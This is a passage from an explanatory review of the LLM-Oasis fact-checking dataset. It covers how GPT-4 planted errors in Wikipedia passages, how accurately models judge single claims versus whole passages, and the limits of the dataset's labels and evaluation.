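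Detailed labels also take a lot of work to produce, which keeps datasets small. With 159 false claims, chance could move a recall of 80% up or down by about six points, and probably more, since claims from the same answer tend to be related. FastFact-Sent avoids this by giving thousands of sentences one label each, but when a checker gets a sentence wrong, you can't tell from the label whether the mistake came from the search or the reading.

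## LLM-Oasis: the same facts as claims and as passages

Researchers can build a much larger dataset than Factcheck-Bench by planting the errors themselves, because they then know which texts are wrong. In *Truth or Mirage?*, Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 do this with more than 81,000 Wikipedia passages.

LLM-Oasis was built in response to FEVER's focus on single claims. The LLM-Oasis paper argues that real texts usually contain several facts, so a checker should be able to take a raw text and decide whether anything in it is wrong. The dataset contains both passages and single claims from them, so researchers can compare how well a model judges a fact alone with how well it judges a text that contains the fact.

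### One passage, two versions

The team started from the 80,000 or so most visited English Wikipedia pages of 2023 and picked a five-sentence passage at random from each. A single prompt then gave GPT-4 four tasks, which the paper illustrates with a shorter passage about the Amazon rainforest:

1. **Extract the claims.** GPT-4 listed five, including that the region covers territory in nine nations and that Brazil contains 60% of the rainforest.
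2. **Falsify the most relevant one.** GPT-4 replaced the claim about Brazil with "The majority of the forest is contained within Peru."
3. **Write a true paraphrase** of the passage, with as little of the original wording as possible.
4. **Write a false version** that differs from the paraphrase only in the planted error.

The paraphrase matters because language models have probably seen the Wikipedia passage in training, and a search program might find an exact copy of it.

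The LLM-Oasis prompt banned simple negations and changes to dates, numbers and names. Simple negations had left telltale words in FEVER's claims. GPT-4 did not always follow these rules. For example, it replaced Brazil with Peru, and one example in the annotation guidelines differs from the original claim only by the word "not".

The errors are meant to be subtle, and some are debatable. In another example, GPT-4 changed a claim that Einstein developed the theory of relativity to say that he developed quantum mechanics. Einstein made important early contributions to quantum theory, so the altered claim is partly an exaggeration.

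| | LLM-Oasis |
|---|---|
| Pairs of true and false passages | 81,275 |
| Extracted claims | 681,201 |
| Average claims per passage | 8.4 |
| Average length of a true passage | 82.9 tokens |
| Average length of a false passage | 86.5 tokens |

GPT-4 cost the team about $2,000, or roughly 2.5 cents per pair.

### Checking GPT-4's work

Five linguists checked 1,750 examples from each step, including 100 that all five labelled.

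| Step | Judged correct | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 96.8% | 0.81 |
| Falsifying a claim | 98.6% | 0.84 |
| Writing the true passage | 90.4% | 0.73 |
| Writing the false passage | 89.2% | 0.72 |

When extracting claims, GPT-4 sometimes presented a hypothetical statement as fact, much as FActScore's splitter could drop a condition. Some falsifications changed a word but not the meaning, such as replacing "authored" with "wrote". The rewritten passages occasionally lost details, such as the month in which Russia formed its armed forces.

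These rates miss some problems. The linguists checked whether each extracted claim matched the passage, but not whether the list was complete. They also judged a falsified claim mainly by comparing it with the original. The guidelines seem to treat "The Plateau served as a model for other districts" as a false version of a claim that it was a model for colonial capitals. Both claims could be true, and FEVER's rules would have required evidence that ruled out the new one.

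For the final tests, Scirè and colleagues kept only examples that no annotator had marked as faulty at any step. The *LLM-Oasis* dataset page from Babelscape, the company behind the project, lists about 1,710 passages and 2,660 claims in these test sets. The team recommends using the unchecked data only for training.

### Accuracy on claims and on passages

In the claim test, a model receives one claim with a short text as evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. In the passage test, it receives either the true or the false version of a passage and decides whether the passage contains a factual error. Models took the passage test both from memory and with 30 Wikipedia passages that a search program supplied as evidence.

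The table gives balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50%. Ranges cover the different prompts that the team tried.

| System | Claims, with the right evidence | Passages, from memory | Passages, with retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 72.9–80.7% | 51.2–56.2% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 91.8–94.1% | 57.5–61.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2–93.9% | 60.8% | 68.0% |
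| Scirè and colleagues' pipeline | 93.3% | – | 69.2% |

Llama 3.3 judged claims about as well as GPT-4o, but it did little better than guessing on passages. Retrieved evidence raised GPT-4o's score by seven points but did not raise Llama's.

Asking models to explain their reasoning before answering also affected the two tests differently. Without worked examples in the prompt, this request improved the claim scores of all eight language models, with GPT-4o rising from 89.5% to 93.9%. On passages, the same request lowered the scores of four of the seven models tested, including Llama 3.3.

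In an earlier version of the paper, Scirè and colleagues wrote that the pipeline significantly surpassed every language model they tested. They ran a statistical test for the final version and found that its narrow lead over GPT-4o could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The pipeline also had the advantage of training on LLM-Oasis, though its three models have only about a billion parameters in total.

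### How the pipeline reaches a verdict

The pipeline follows the familiar sequence of splitting, searching and judging:

1. A small language model splits the passage into claims.
2. For each claim, a search model ranks 2.5 million Wikipedia passages and returns the top 30.
3. An entailment model compares the claim with these passages in order. If a passage supports the claim, the pipeline accepts the claim and stops looking. If a passage contradicts it, the pipeline rejects the claim and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next passage.
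4. If none of the 30 passages settles the matter, the pipeline counts the claim as verified.
5. It calls the whole passage factual only if it has accepted every claim.

The order of the search results can determine the verdict under this procedure. If the entailment model wrongly finds support for the claim about Peru in the first passage, the check ends before it reaches a second passage that places most of the forest in Brazil.

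The rule in step 4 is unusual because it accepts a claim when the search finds nothing about it. Suppose a text says that Edith Marlow built the library in Tarnwick, and the search finds nothing about this. The LLM-Oasis pipeline would accept the claim, but FActScore would count it as unsupported. Pavlíček and colleagues would label it NOTENOUGHINFO, because their program gives a firm verdict only if the model assigns a confidence of at least 0.6 to a passage supporting or refuting the claim.

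Accepting claims that the evidence leaves unsettled makes sense on LLM-Oasis. Each planted error contradicts a Wikipedia passage in the collection, and the search model finds the relevant passage about 95% of the time, so a claim is probably true if the search finds no contradiction. The rule would be risky for checking ordinary answers from a language model, which may contain inventions that no website contradicts. In VeriScore's human study, this pipeline would have accepted the 42% of claims that search results left unsettled, whether or not they were true.

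### How errors on claims add up

The pipeline's entailment model classifies 93.3% of claims correctly, but the full pipeline classifies only 69.2% of passages correctly. Step 5 accounts for some of this drop, because a single wrongly rejected claim makes the pipeline reject a true passage. An illustrative calculation, which is not part of the paper's analysis, shows how large this effect could be.

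Suppose a checker judges each claim correctly with probability p, whether the claim is true or false, and its mistakes are independent. It then accepts a true passage with n claims with probability pⁿ. For the average LLM-Oasis passage this is

0.933^8.4 ≈ 56%,

so the checker would reject 44% of true passages. For a biography with 35 claims, the chance of acceptance would fall to about 9%.

A false passage gets through only if the checker misses the planted error and also accepts every other claim. The probability of this is

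(1 − p) × pⁿ⁻¹ = 0.067 × 0.933^7.4 ≈ 4%.

The checker would therefore flag 96% of false passages, and its balanced accuracy would be about 76%. The table shows the same calculation for other values of p.

| Accuracy on each claim | True passages accepted | False passages flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 95% | 68% |
| 93.3% | 56% | 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 77% | 98% | 88% |
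| 99% | 92% | 99% | 95% |

The checker would need to judge almost 99% of claims correctly to accept nine out of ten true passages. An accuracy that is excellent for single claims can therefore be too low for a text of only five sentences.

The checker's mistakes are probably not independent, though, since a confusing subject may cause several in the same passage. If they cluster, the checker will make no mistakes on more of the true passages, and the share it accepts could in theory approach 93%. The figure of 93.3% is also an average over true and false claims. A checker that accepted 97% of true claims and caught 89.6% of false ones would have the same average, but it would accept 77% of true passages and have a balanced accuracy on passages of about 85%.

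The real pipeline scored 69.2%, lower than either estimate, so it must have other weaknesses. One may be the number of comparisons it makes. In the claim test, the entailment model compares each claim with one text. In the passage test, it may make up to 30 comparisons for each of about eight claims, or roughly 250 in all, and any of them could produce a wrong verdict.

The splitter could also lose the planted error before the claims are checked. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes an earlier fact checker, FOLK, that also requires every part to be true, and points out that a bad split can make the overall verdict wrong even when the verdict on each part is right. Scirè and colleagues compared their splitter's claims with the reference lists only by similarity of wording or meaning, which can miss the loss of one important detail.

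When Scirè and colleagues gave language models retrieved evidence, nearly all of them leaned strongly towards calling passages factual and often missed the planted error. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was the exception, but its balanced accuracy was still only 57.6%. Compounding doesn't explain the language models' results, because it should make a checker that judges claims one by one reject too many true passages.

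The language models read each passage as a whole, and the prompt did not make them examine every claim. They may also have relied on how familiar the text looked. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found this kind of error in a small claim-checking model trained for the study. The model sometimes accepted an unsupported claim because its words resembled those of the evidence. A false passage in LLM-Oasis differs from Wikipedia on only one point, so a model that judges by overall resemblance would tend to accept it.

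### Why the two scores are hard to compare

GPT-4o scores about 25 points lower when it judges passages instead of claims, but that change may not explain the whole drop because the two tests also differ in other ways, as Scirè and colleagues acknowledge. In the claim test, the model gets exactly the evidence it needs, in about 100 tokens, while in the passage test with retrieval it gets search results, and the text averages about 4,000 tokens.

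Separating these effects would take four tests, and GPT-4o took only two of them:

| GPT-4o | Only the right evidence | Retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single claim | 88.2–93.9% | Not tested |
| Whole passage | Not tested | 68.0% |

If GPT-4o judged whole passages well when given only the right evidence, the problem would lie mainly in the search results. If it still did badly, the passages themselves would be the more likely cause.

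FEVER's baseline gives some reason to think the evidence is part of the difficulty. Its entailment model judged only one claim at a time, yet it did much worse with whole introductions than with the annotated sentences. That model was far weaker than GPT-4o, so the effect may not be the same size for GPT-4o.

Scirè and colleagues tested the effect of long inputs by cutting the text given to seven open models to various lengths. Llama 3.3 scored 58.8% with both 2,000 and 18,000 tokens. The researchers conclude that length alone doesn't hurt performance. However, Llama had scored 59.2% with no evidence, so it seems to have made little use of the retrieved passages at any length. The test did not include GPT-4o, the only language model that gained more than two points from the evidence.

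There is a similar gap when GPT-4o works without evidence. It classified only 60.8% of passages correctly, compared with almost nine in ten of FEVER's supported and refuted claims. Errors may be harder to notice inside a passage, but FEVER's claims are also simpler, and their wording often gives away the answer. Scirè and colleagues did not test GPT-4o on the LLM-Oasis claims without evidence, so the results don't show whether it overlooked the errors in the passages or didn't know the facts.

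The claim test may also be too easy. Its evidence is the true paraphrase, which GPT-4 wrote from the list of claims, so a true claim nearly always has a close match in the evidence, and a false one has a sentence that contradicts it. The test leaves out claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, which were the hardest kind in FEVER and FEVEROUS.

The LLM-Oasis paper also does not report how well a classifier would do if it saw only the claim. In the test, every original claim is true and every falsified claim is false, so a classifier could predict the label from any habit in the way GPT-4 writes falsehoods. This is less of a risk in the training data, which also pair claims with the false passages. For example, the false passage about the Amazon supports the claim about Peru and contradicts the one about Brazil. Symmetric FEVER uses the same idea, but in LLM-Oasis each falsified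 claim still appears with two texts that contradict it and only one that supports it.

The passages could contain cues too. GPT-4 produced the false passages by rewriting the true ones, and they are on average 3.6 tokens longer. Nobody has shown that a model can exploit these differences, but broadly similar flaws have misled researchers before. *PARALLAX* (2026) examined six widely used datasets for detecting hallucinations and concluded that much of the field's reported progress came from how researchers had built the datasets. Once it controlled for one such flaw, most established detectors did little better than chance.

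### One label for a whole passage

If a passage has eight claims and one is false, its factual precision is 87.5%, but LLM-Oasis labels it as not factual. This strict label suits, for example, a publisher who wants to stop any text with an error. It is also easy to assign when a passage contains exactly one planted error. The team limited each passage to one error because several would have made the false passages easier to spot.

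Such labels have the same effect in data from real claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* split real claims into parts and had people label both the parts and the whole claims. They labelled 8% of the parts false, compared with 20% of the whole claims. When one false part can make a whole claim false, longer statements will be labelled false more often, even if their writers are no less accurate.

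*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks define hallucination, points out that a label on a whole answer doesn't show where the error is. A checker can also get credit for the wrong reason. If a model accepts the false claim about Peru but mistakenly thinks the Amazon covers eight countries instead of nine, it will call the passage "not factual" and get full credit. The FEVER score requires evidence, but the LLM-Oasis passage test requires neither evidence nor the location of the error.

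Asking the model to mark the faulty words would solve this problem but make scoring harder, because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. In the Amazon passage, one annotator might mark "Peru" and another might mark the whole clause. Belikova and Rykov show that the same marking by a model can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference labels cover characters, words, names or sentences.

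### Planted errors and real ones

Scirè and colleagues designed LLM-Oasis to help detect language models' unintended errors rather than deliberate misinformation, but GPT-4 produced the errors in the dataset on request. A model asked to write a falsehood has, in some sense, access to the correct fact, so its errors may be of a different kind from those a model makes when it lacks the answer.

The ban on changing names, numbers and dates makes this difference larger, although GPT-4 sometimes ignored the ban. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted the errors in 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. More than half were wrong names, numbers or dates. Journalists made those mistakes, but the researchers also found many swapped names in a set of incorrect answers by language models. A checker trained on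 LLM-Oasis would have relatively few such errors to learn from.

Real texts also contain errors at a different rate. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of chatbot answers from real conversations, compared with half the passages in LLM-Oasis. This rate affects how far a user can trust a warning. The imaginary checker with 93.3% accuracy on each claim would be right in about 68% of its warnings if half the texts were false, but in only about 50% if 31.4% were false.

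Training on planted errors can still be useful. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a model to find errors that another model had inserted into reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 genuine hallucinations. The model caught all 20, so its training did carry over to real errors. But its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms if that rate applies to the remaining reviews. Someone using it would have had to check more than a dozen flagged reviews for each real error.

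LLM-Oasis shares several of FEVER's other limits. Its facts come from popular Wikipedia pages, its texts are in English, and its passages contain little of the advice and opinion found in ordinary answers. The true passages can also become outdated, so the team plans to update them.

### Results from newer models

The strongest language model that Scirè and colleagues tested was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may well do much better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, the highest score was once 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 44. That test uses questions rather than passages with planted errors, but checking passages from memory also depends on what a model knows.

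In a closer comparison, Iwamoto and colleagues planted errors in Nikkei articles by changing names, figures, dates and other words, then asked models to find the wrong words without searching for evidence. GPT-5.4, which is much newer than GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 52%. This task is harder than LLM-Oasis because the model must locate the error as well as detect it. Some errors, such as a small change to a company's sales figure, may also have been impossible to recognise from memory. GPT-5.4 still had trouble with subtle errors in ordinary prose when it had no evidence, but the test did not measure how well it would do with a search engine.
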